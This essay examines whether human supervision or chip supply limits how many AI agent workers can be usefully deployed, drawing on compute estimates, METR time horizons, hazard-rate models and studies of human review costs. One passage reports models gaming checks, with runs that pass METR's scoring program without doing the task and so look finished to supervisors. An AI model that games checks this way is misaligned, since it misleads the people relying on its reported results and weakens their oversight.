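# Human oversight as the limit on how many AI workers can be used

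## The claim that supervisors, not chips, limit the number of AI workers

An AI model is software, so anyone with enough chips can run many copies at once. The leading AI companies now sell models that work as agents. A person describes a task, and the model plans the steps, uses tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and returns a result. An AI worker is one running copy of a model that works this way, with some independence. A supervisor is a person who assigns tasks to AI workers, answers their questions, and checks or corrects their results.

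Most estimates of how many AI workers the world could have start from the number of chips. A rival view is that the limit may be the number of people available to check the work, because AI workers make mistakes that people often have to find. If so, a company that bought ten times the chips and kept the same staff would get little more useful work. Which limit applies affects how fast present models could change an economy, since chip makers can double the stock of chips in a year, but the number of experienced checkers, such as accountants, can't grow that fast.

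### Counting AI workers from chips

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average about three-quarters of a word. Two token counts give the chip limit, the number of AI workers that the available chips can run at once:

$$C = \frac{T}{t}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens the chips can produce per hour, and $t$ is the number one AI worker uses per hour.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, published by the research organisation Epoch AI in October 2025, is the most fully documented estimate of this kind. Epoch AI first estimated OpenAI's total output from its hardware. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100 equivalents for running models (the H100 is an Nvidia chip used as a common unit), enough for some 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations a day. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, needed 100 to 600 billion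 operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, it also estimated output from usage. Four billion ChatGPT messages a day at 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as much again from software customers, make 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

The number of tokens equivalent to one worker's day was harder to estimate. One approach uses the speed of human thought, around 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, OpenAI's output would equal 80 million workers. But a GPT-5 token may not be equivalent to a token of human thought, so the other approach uses the number of tokens GPT-5 needs to do a person's work. On software tasks collected by the evaluator METR that take a person an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. An eight-hour day of such work would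 take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

That figure covers only tasks the model can already do. It also counts eight-hour days of work, but chips run around the clock, so the same flow of tokens supports about 2.3 million AI workers at any one moment, or roughly five per H100. *Compute as People* instead equates half an hour of H100 time with an hour of expert labour, which makes two AI workers per chip. The 4 million or so H100 equivalents installed at the end of 2024 would then support 8 million AI workers, compared with about a billion human knowledge workers. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Sholto Douglas, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, estimated a hundred per chip by dividing an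 H100's 1,000 tokens a second by a human pace of 10. Douglas and Epoch AI differ only about twofold on what a chip produces. The rest of the gap comes from $t$, and *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference* rightly singles out tokens per unit of useful work as poorly measured.

The number of AI workers that chips can support also depends on how much text each worker has to keep in view. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's Blackwell chips, Nvidia's newer generation, can produce 20 billion output tokens a second when each request carries 8,000 tokens of input, but only 500 million at 128,000 tokens of input, which is closer to a long session of agent work. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) allots each AI worker 57.6 million output tokens for a 160-hour month, or 100 a second. At that rate, the chips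 could support 200 million AI workers with the short requests but only 5 million with the long ones. The second post's own estimate for the world in early 2026 was 6.8 million, based on three methods. One of them calculates how many AI workers the AI providers' combined revenue, about $90 billion a year, could pay for.

The number of AI chips has grown since most of these estimates were made. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates the world total at around 20 million H100 equivalents. If every chip did nothing but run models, that would be enough for 40 to 100 million AI workers, at two to five per chip. These counts are reliable only to about an order of magnitude.

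### The two limits

A constraint is binding when loosening it a little would change the outcome. A bakery with ten ovens and enough dough to fill two gains nothing from an eleventh oven, because the dough is binding and the ovens are slack.

For AI workers the second constraint is human attention. The supervision load, written $h$, is the number of hours of human attention needed per hour of AI work. If $S$ supervisors give all their working time to the job, they supply $S$ hours of attention every hour, and they can keep $S/h$ AI workers usefully employed. That is the supervision limit. The number actually employed to some purpose is the smaller of the two:

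$$N = \min\left(C, \frac{S}{h}\right)$$

A company with 1,000 supervisors can support 10,000 AI workers at a load of 0.1, or six minutes of attention for each hour of AI work. If it owns enough chips to run 50,000, the chips for 40,000 of them sit idle, and buying more only adds to the idle stock. Cutting the load to 0.02, a little over a minute per hour, would let the same supervisors support all 50,000. Below that load, the number of chips becomes the limit.

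| Supervision load | Supervision limit | Chip limit | Usefully employed | Chip capacity left idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90,000 |
| 0.02 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

The two limits are equal when the load $h$ is $S/C$, here 1,000 / 50,000 = 0.02. So the claim that supervisors are the limit means that $h$ is greater than $S/C$.

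When supervision is the limit, faster AI workers do not increase total output. Suppose a better chip lets each AI worker finish an hour's work in thirty minutes, but a person still needs as long as before to check each result. Each worker then produces twice as many results per hour, so the same supervisors can keep only half as many workers busy, and total output stays the same.

The strength of the claim depends on who counts as a supervisor. By the count in *Compute as People*, knowledge workers outnumbered potential AI workers by more than a hundred to one at the end of 2024, so supervisors could not have run short if any knowledge worker could supervise any AI worker. Even Epoch AI's 7 million AI workers would need 700,000 full-time supervisors at a load of 0.1, and the world has about 30 million software engineers. The claim is therefore weak for the world as a whole at 2025 chip stocks.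 It is much more plausible for a single firm or speciality, where $S$ means the hours that people with the right knowledge can spare from their other work. It also gets stronger over time if loads stay the same, because Epoch AI projects that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size will grow 3.4-fold a year, and the supply of skilled people grows far more slowly.

The evidence on which limit binds today is mixed. The same analysis found that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, and noted that Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. Chips would probably not be in such demand if a lack of supervision had left most of them idle. But much of the demand comes from search summaries and chat, which need no supervisor in the relevant sense, and a firm short of reviewers may still buy more tokens so that each AI worker can think longer or try again. Software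 teams complain of a shortage of people to review code. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) says that review once kept pace because senior engineers read code faster than juniors wrote it. Agents now produce code faster than seniors can review it, so the constraint has become "a person being confident the change is right". *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) finds support for a similar view in a study by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who analysed 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. Chips can be scarce across the market while a particular firm is short of reviewers, because each firm has its own limits on chips and supervision.

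There may be other limits, since the formula assumes that enough work exists and that it can be split among AI workers running in parallel. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running large numbers of agents in parallel brings dramatic gains in capability. If that is right, some extra copies would be of little use however many people supervised them.

### The dispute over models that stop improving

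The question grew out of an argument about what present AI could do if it got no better. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Douglas and an Anthropic colleague, Trenton Bricken, told the host, Dwarkesh Patel, that white-collar work was on course for automation within about five years even if progress in algorithms stopped. Douglas argued that existing algorithms would suffice given enough of the right data, and that the salaries at stake were large enough to make collecting it profitable, even if developers had to teach the models every task separately. This scenario holds the algorithms fixed but lets the models keep training, job by job, so it is more generous than assuming only copies of today's models.

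Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, disagreed. Patel expected that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because models do not learn on the job. Patel had spent over a hundred hours building small tools for the podcast, to tidy transcripts or pick out clips, and rated the models five out of ten at such work. A human editor at that level would improve with feedback. A model could learn Patel's preferences during a session but lost them when it ended, so Patel still paid a person to do the transcripts. In December 2025, Patel also argued against training models in one skill at a time, in remarks reproduced in *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). Patel reasoned that if models will soon learn for themselves, the practice is pointless, and if they will not, human-level AI is not close.

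Patel's complaint applies directly to supervision limits, although he was not writing about them. A new employee takes up a lot of a manager's time in the first month and much less by the sixth. An AI worker that forgets its corrections needs them again, so its supervision load stays near the first-month level unless somebody finds a way to write the lessons down. One respondent, whose reply is reproduced with the essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) page, also doubted that mass automation would happen without further progress, but thought the main obstacle for most useful tasks was something other than learning. The respondent also wrote that models judge less reliably than people whether they have done a task well, a weakness that adds to the supervisor's work.

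Both limits came up in the original conversation. Douglas thought it highly likely that a shortage of chips for running models would be a constraint in 2027 and 2028. Bricken predicted that people would soon be launching a hundred agents at a time, and that the bottleneck could become "can I as the human verify the answer".

By November 2026 Patel had changed position on many things, but not on this. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Patel expected AI to speed up AI research, which would produce systems that can do what present ones cannot. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel called it "totally wrong" to think that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar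 work. It could solve the most famous problems in mathematics, Patel said, "but it can't be my video editor". So a person can expect superintelligence within four years and still think that copying the models of 2026 would leave most office jobs in place.

### The argument in four premises

The case for a supervision limit rests on four premises:

1. AI workers often make errors on tasks long enough to be valuable.
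2. Finding those errors takes human time, and more output takes more of it.
3. Neither machines nor a check of a small sample can replace that time.
4. Work that nobody has checked loses money on average.

The first three assumptions keep the supervision load well above zero. Without the fourth, a firm could skip the checking and run as many AI workers as it had chips for. Even if all four hold, supervisors limit the number of AI workers only where $h$ exceeds $S/C$, and whether it does has to be measured.

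The premise about errors concerns the length of tasks as much as the skill of the model. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, so it fails on the other half of tasks that long. A record of real jobs lasting a day or more, in which models made errors as rarely as employees whose work nobody rechecks, would refute the premise. The models would not need to be perfect, since firms already accept some mistakes from their staff.

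The claim assumes that checking AI work takes a lot of a supervisor's time, which is uncertain. Bricken pointed out that judging an answer is generally much easier than producing one, and a supervisor who needs thirty seconds to judge a day's work would hardly limit the number of AI workers. The premise would be false if people could catch most of the serious faults in long pieces of AI work, and if the time this took stayed short as the work grew longer. Osmani's observation that agents write faster than anyone reads supports the premise, at least for code that someone has to read.

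People already automate part of the checking. Osmani has AI agents sort the queue of incoming code changes, and Bricken suggested automatic scoring, or treating a finding as likelier to be true when twenty agents out of a hundred reach it independently. Douglas's rule of thumb, given on the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that a model can probably apply grading criteria if an ordinary passer-by could, while matters of expertise and taste are harder. Refuting the third premise would require such methods, or human checks on a small sample, to let through as few serious errors as full human review does, in ordinary use and across a large share of valuable work. If they succeeded on only a few kinds of task, the limit would still apply to the rest.

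The low price of AI work casts the most doubt on the last premise. In Epoch AI's 2025 example, an hour of debugging costs $50 to $100 when a software engineer does it and $1 to $10 when GPT-5 does. The saving would pay for many failed attempts, but not for one bad fault that reached customers. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call human verification a key bottleneck and expect firms to avoid it by using unverified work, which would let hidden risks build up. This would not by itself refute the premise, because the firms may be losing money without having noticed yet. A firm would refute it by using unchecked results, bearing the full cost of their faults, and still coming out ahead. That firm would not need anyone to review results one by one for that work, and the number of AI workers it could run would depend far more on its chips.

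## How errors add up over a long task

The case for a supervision limit begins with errors, and the simplest reason to expect them is arithmetic. Suppose a task has $n$ steps and an AI worker gets each one right with probability $q$. Suppose also that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, and that a single error ruins the result. The success rate, the share of attempts whose result is correct, is then

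$$p = q^n$$

At $q$ = 99%, a 10-step task succeeds 90.4% of the time, a 100-step task 36.6% of the time, and a 1,000-step task about once in 23,000 attempts. To complete a 100-step task 99% of the time, the AI worker would have to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

An error affects the rest of a long task only when later steps depend on earlier ones. A thousand invoices processed at 99% accuracy come out as about 990 good invoices and ten bad ones, because no invoice depends on the one before. Somebody still has to find the ten bad invoices, but the error rate doesn't rise with the number of invoices. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the same distinction. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where errors compound because each fix exposes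 new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### From steps to hours

Nobody can count the steps in most office work, so researchers measure a task by the time it takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people on a set of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of success against human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task a model can do, not how long the model can run, since AI workers usually finish several times faster than people.

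Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that one number per model explains most of this data. In Ord's account a model has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task. That chance is the hazard rate: the probability of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task, given none so far. A constant hazard rate is the step formula with very small steps, and it gives each model a half-life, as a radioactive atom has:

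$$p = 0.5^{\,t/T_{50}}$$

Here $t$ is the length of the task in human time and $T_{50}$ is the model's 50% time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. By the same formula, a model reaches 80% success on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon, and 99% on tasks 1/69 as long.

In early 2026 Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long machines or patients survive. It has a second parameter, $\kappa$, which lets the hazard rate change during the task:

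$$p = \exp\left(-\ln 2\,\left(\frac{t}{T_{50}}\right)^{\kappa}\right)$$

At $\kappa$ = 1 this is Ord's formula. Below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so an AI worker that gets through the first hour without failing is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Every model was significantly below 1, which persuaded Ord to give up the constant hazard rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. Ord also noted that newer models had longer horizons but nearly the same $\kappa$, so the shape of the curve had hardly changed.

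### What a 27-hour horizon means

Hamilton's data ended with models from late 2025, and horizons have grown a great deal since then. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour for the best models in March 2025. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had earlier found a doubling time of around 7 months for 2019 to 2025.

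The table applies both formulas to a 27-hour horizon. The last column uses Hamilton's value of $\kappa$ for humans, applied to an imaginary person who also succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks.

| Length of task | Constant hazard rate ($\kappa$ = 1) | $\kappa$ = 0.7 | Human value ($\kappa$ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 93% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 81% | 74% | 64% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
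| 40 hours | 36% | 40% | 45% |
| 160 hours | 2% | 9% | 26% |

For a task of one working day, it makes little difference which of the two AI columns is right. A firm that assigned a hundred such tasks would get about 19 bad results under a constant hazard rate or 26 with $\kappa$ = 0.7, mixed in with the good ones.

The choice of formula matters much more when the work must be right. Under a constant hazard rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon reaches 99% success only on tasks shorter than about 24 minutes. With $\kappa$ = 0.7, the limit is about 4 minutes. An employer can therefore learn very little from a 50% horizon about work such as payroll, where even one failure in a hundred may be too many. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR's own curve, the log-logistic, fits the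 data slightly better than the Weibull, but according to Ord it gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. Ord calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain".

There are two more reasons to distrust the formulas at 99% reliability. With the human value of $\kappa$, a person with a 27-hour horizon would reach 99% only on tasks of about one second, which is absurd. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that the difficulty of METR's tasks for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, a range that includes both of the 99% estimates above. Cutting a 24-minute task to 4 minutes may therefore improve reliability much less than either formula implies.

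METR publishes 80% horizons, which allow a rough check on $\kappa$ for 2026 models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the 50% and 80% horizons for six recent models from METR's data file. The last column of the table below gives the value of $\kappa$ at which a Weibull curve passes through both points.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 | 0.63 |
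| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 | 0.61 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 | 0.66 |

A constant hazard rate would give a ratio of 3.1 between the 50% and 80% horizons for every model. All six ratios are higher, and the implied values of $\kappa$ are close to Hamilton's lower figures. This isn't a proper refit, because both horizons come from METR's fitted curve instead of the raw results. The intervals are also wide (5 to 61 hours for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6). But there is no sign here that newer models have become reliable in a different way. If the same ratios hold at a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the 80% horizon of today's best public models is between about 2.6 and 6.3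 hours.

The trend could change this quickly. For 99% success on eight-hour tasks, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 550 hours under a constant hazard rate, or about 3,400 hours with $\kappa$ = 0.7. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, models would reach those levels in 16 and 25 months, respectively. The premise about errors applies to present models, and it could be out of date for checkable software tasks by the end of 2028.

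### The limits of METR's tasks

The 27-hour horizon is an imprecise estimate. METR's previous set had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and only five of them took people 16 hours or more. METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with that set. The November update added longer tasks, but it still depends on how long tasks take people, which is hard to measure accurately. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in these times, as large as the usual spread between people, would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

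The contractors METR timed were skilled, with about five years' experience on average, but they had also never seen the code or the problem before. An employee who knows the system would often need much less time, so a 27-hour task on METR's scale may be well under three days' work for the person whose job an AI worker would take over.

Cheating also distorts the results, because models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. Metavert reports METR's finding that at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours turned out on review to be illegitimate. METR couldn't give a robust horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. For a supervisor, a run that passes the automatic test without doing the task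 is worse than an open failure, because the work looks finished.

### Real projects

METR's tasks are cleaner than most paid work because they are self-contained and have clear criteria that a program can check. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that they did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when an algorithm scored it.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) comes closer to a real market by testing AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often evaluators judge an agent's work to be at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

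That is a sixteenfold rise in little more than a year, but the best model's work still fell short on nearly six projects in ten. The index isn't an exact measure of fatal errors, since a client might accept something a little worse than the professional's version at a tiny fraction of the price. But a client who wants professional quality still needs someone to check the results and pick out the 41 good deliveries in every hundred.

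Other tests on real work had similar results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee. METR's new open-ended tasks included designing AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

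People fail too, which is a fair objection to inferring a supervision limit directly from time horizons. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people tested. In the table for a 27-hour horizon, the imaginary person does worse than the AI worker on every task shorter than 27 hours. Firms hire contractors with similar failure rates without ruling out hiring many of them, but they usually review a new contractor's work. Employees whose work nobody rechecks have normally had months to earn that trust on tasks they know well. METR compared models with newcomers to the tasks, so its results can't show whether AI workers have reached the same standard.

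### Do errors become rarer as a task goes on?

A falling hazard rate can arise even when no AI worker becomes safer over time. This matters to a supervisor who wants to leave AI workers alone for long periods, because the falling rate suggests that a worker that has started well will probably continue well, and so needs checking only in the first hour.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.1% chance of a fatal error at each step, and half are hard, with a 1.9% chance. The average chance at the first step is 1%. After 100 steps, 90% of the easy tasks but only 15% of the hard ones have avoided a fatal error. Because most of the remaining tasks are easy, the average chance of a fatal error at the next step has fallen to about 0.35%, even though the chance within each task has stayed the same.

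Variation in error rates between tasks also raises the overall success rate. About 53% of these tasks get through 100 steps without an error, compared with the 36.6% that would if every task had the average error rate. The step formula therefore underestimates the success rate when errors cluster in certain tasks.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any Weibull curve with $\kappa$ of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate, or from tasks whose hazard rates rise as they go on. Each task in METR's set has only one length, so no curve through the results, however well measured, can show that hazard rates fall within a task.

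There is good evidence that errors cluster by task. GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeds on about a third of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. According to an analysis that Zhao cites, 83% of the sets of repeated runs across METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if runs had been independent. The longest tasks show a similar split. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, but only four reliably, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

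When errors cluster in certain kinds of task, supervision gets easier in one way and harder in another. If a firm can learn which kinds its AI workers always get right, it can stop checking those and give people the kinds the AI workers always fail. But retrying doesn't help with a task that the model always fails, and six copies of the model may agree on a wrong answer.

Zhao also tested whether a model is more likely to get the same early steps wrong when the task is longer. Qwen3-8B worked through chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplied the last result by one listed number and added another. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task. Across 100 chains, each run eight times, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, and tasks of 48 and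 96 steps, the drop was 31.5 percentage points.

The largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though on Qwen3-8B these added only 144 tokens. These were small models doing artificial sums, and the size of the effect may not carry over to a leading model writing software. The direction of the effect is still worrying because long real tasks usually come with long instructions and a lot of background material. The effect also undermines the usual reading of METR's data, that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task.

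Zhao's reanalysis of METR's repeated runs found no evidence that hazard rates fall within a task. For five leading models in the older data, the runs suggested that hazard rates rise, but this result depends on an assumption that the arithmetic experiment showed can fail. The safest conclusion is that nobody yet knows whether an AI worker becomes more or less reliable as a job goes on, so a supervisor has no good reason to relax after the first hour.

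### Repairing errors

The step formula treats every error as fatal, but AI workers notice and repair many of their own. A coding model runs its tests, reads the error message and changes the code. If an AI worker repairs a share $r$ of its errors before they do damage, the success rate becomes

$$p = \bigl(1 - (1-q)(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With $q$ = 99% and $r$ = 90%, a 100-step task succeeds 90.5% of the time, compared with 36.6% without repairs. Repairing nine out of ten errors has the same effect as using a model that makes a tenth as many.

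The argument that models can repair their own errors is a strong objection to multiplying raw error rates, but a much weaker one to the measured horizons, which already include repair. METR lets a model work through many steps with its tools and scores only the final result. When a model with a 27-hour horizon fails a fifth or a quarter of its eight-hour tasks, those failures come from errors that remain after it has repaired what it could. The remaining errors are likely to be ones that cause no visible failure, such as a misread instruction, which are also the hardest for a supervisor to spot.

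Splitting a long task into short ones doesn't remove the errors either, unless something catches them between the pieces. Under a constant hazard rate, eight one-hour pieces all succeed 81% of the time, the same rate as one eight-hour task. If hazard rates really fell within a task, with $\kappa$ = 0.7, splitting would make things worse, because each piece would start at the higher initial rate. All eight pieces would succeed only 58% of the time, compared with 74% for the undivided task.

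Zhao's experiment suggests that splitting a task can help when length itself causes errors. When the model received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24, its error rate returned to about that of a short task, though this required someone to know that value.

### Voting on every step

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) offers a strong counterexample to compounding errors. Its system solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the system made every move correctly. A model that got each move right 99% of the time would have practically no chance of finishing.

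It did so by treating each move as a separate task. A fresh call to the model received the current position and proposed only the next move. The system collected proposals until one was ahead of every other by a set number of votes. It also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, on the theory that a model that rambles is more likely to be confused. If the votes are independent and the lead required is $m$, the chance that a voted step is right is at least

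$$\frac{q^m}{q^m + (1-q)^m}$$

At $q$ = 99%, a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in 970,000, and a full run of a million moves would succeed about a third of the time. A lead of four raises that success rate to 99%. Each extra vote in the lead divides the error rate by about 99, so making very long tasks reliable takes little extra computing power, and no person has to check any of the moves.

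The puzzle was unusually well suited to this. The researchers supplied the strategy, so the model never had to make or revise a plan. Every position had exactly one correct next move, so the system could compare votes by matching text. Voting also requires the model to give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If the model tends to make the same mistake each time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, and METR's repeated runs suggest that such repeated mistakes are common on harder tasks.

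Some office work, such as copying figures from forms or converting records from one format to another, resembles the puzzle. For that work, the premise about errors is weak, even over very long runs. It is much stronger for a market analysis or a new piece of software, where much of the job is deciding what the steps should be. Two good market analyses can also differ in every sentence, which leaves no matching answers to count as votes.

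## What a human check costs and how many errors it catches

When two good answers to a task can differ in every sentence, a person usually has to judge whether a result is right. The argument's second premise is that this judging takes human time, and that more output takes more of it. The limit this puts on the number of AI workers depends on how long each check takes and what share of the errors it catches.

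### How supervisors spend their time

Supervising a task can involve four kinds of work: stating the task with whatever background the AI worker needs, reading the result, testing it (for example, by running the code or looking up the sources), and correcting what is wrong. The checking cost, $v$, covers only reading and testing one result, while the supervision load covers all four kinds of work.

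Explaining a task to an AI can take as long as checking the result. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* surveyed 6,000 full-time office workers in the US, the UK and Australia, who estimated that they spent 6.4 hours a week on this work. They spent 2.3 of those hours giving the AI context and 2.2 supervising its output. Debugging, rerunning prompts and cleaning up mistakes presumably took most of the rest. The 6.4 hours made up 37% of their time on AI, slightly more than the 36% they spent producing work with it. They also estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week.

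These are people's own estimates. Academics contributed to the study, but Glean sponsors the institute that published it, according to the Miami Herald. Glean sells software that gives AI tools access to a firm's internal information, so it benefits from a finding that AI lacks context.

Supervisors can't save much time by describing tasks carelessly. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, and GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that people would still have to describe what they want even if checking were free, since knowing whether an output is correct doesn't tell anyone what the correct output is. For example, a program can instantly check a staff rota against its rules, but somebody has to write the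 rules first.

### When checking is easier than doing

Anyone can check a finished sudoku in a minute or two, however long it took to solve, by confirming that each of its 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives this example and a larger one. A team of engineers needs years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but anyone can quickly tell whether the site works. The second example holds only for faults that show up in ordinary use. A visitor clicking through the pages won't discover that one oddly formed request exposes every user's private photos. Finding that fault means trying inputs that no normal visitor would send, and the number of such inputs is unlimited.

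A legal memo is much harder to check. Suppose an AI worker writes ten pages that cite thirty cases. A false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one, so the lawyer has to open each case and read enough to see whether it supports the point. The lawyer also has to look for important cases that the memo leaves out. This repeats most of the research, so the AI worker has saved the lawyer little more than the typing. The check is faster if the AI worker quotes the exact passage behind each claim, but the lawyer still has to search for missing cases.

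Some work can't be checked quickly, however much a firm spends. A plan to enter a new market may take three years to succeed or fail. A second consultant can check its arithmetic in an afternoon and offer another opinion, but can't know whether the plan will succeed. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the cost of verification rises with the time feedback takes to arrive. A firm could have AI workers write a thousand such plans in a day and have no reliable way to pick the best one.

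### Measured costs

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues asked professionals from 44 occupations how long they would need for 220 tasks from their own fields. The average was 404 minutes per task, worth $361 at median wages. Assessing the results took expert graders an average of 109 minutes, worth $86. Checking therefore took 27% as long as doing the work and cost 24% as much. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes per task and cost less than a dollar.

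On those figures, an hour of GPT-5's running time requires about 24 hours of review, which is a supervision load of 24. A firm with 1,000 supervisors could keep only about 40 AI workers running. The load would be much lower for AI workers that spend hours on one task, provided the time needed to check each task didn't grow in proportion.

The 109-minute figure probably overstates how long a check takes in an ordinary workplace. The graders hadn't set the tasks, and they had to rank two or more versions of the work instead of reading one. Patwardhan and colleagues also expect reviewers to get faster as they become familiar with a task. But the figure leaves out the time spent writing the instructions.

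Correcting an agent's work takes human time on top of checking it. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two open-source projects. METR reviewed 15 of the resulting pull requests (proposed code changes) and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. The four that passed the projects' own tests would still have needed 26 minutes of fixing on average, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the tasks had taken people. The average for all 15 was 42 minutes. Most of the code lacked adequate tests or documentation, which the automated tests couldn't detect. METR calls these times very rough, and the model is now old.

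METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a larger study of the same gap. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the automated tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in their decisions. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the tests but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Current models are far stronger, and the AI workers couldn't respond to feedback as a human developer would. The study is therefore better evidence of what automated tests miss than of how often AI code fails today.

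People who review AI-written code seem to trust reading less and testing more. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked 239 reviewers to rank eight activities by the time they took. Running the code ranked about one place higher for AI-written changes than for human-written ones, and writing feedback ranked lower. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of 2,590 people, 82% had used AI for their own reviews, but the results did not support the idea that this solves the problem of volume.

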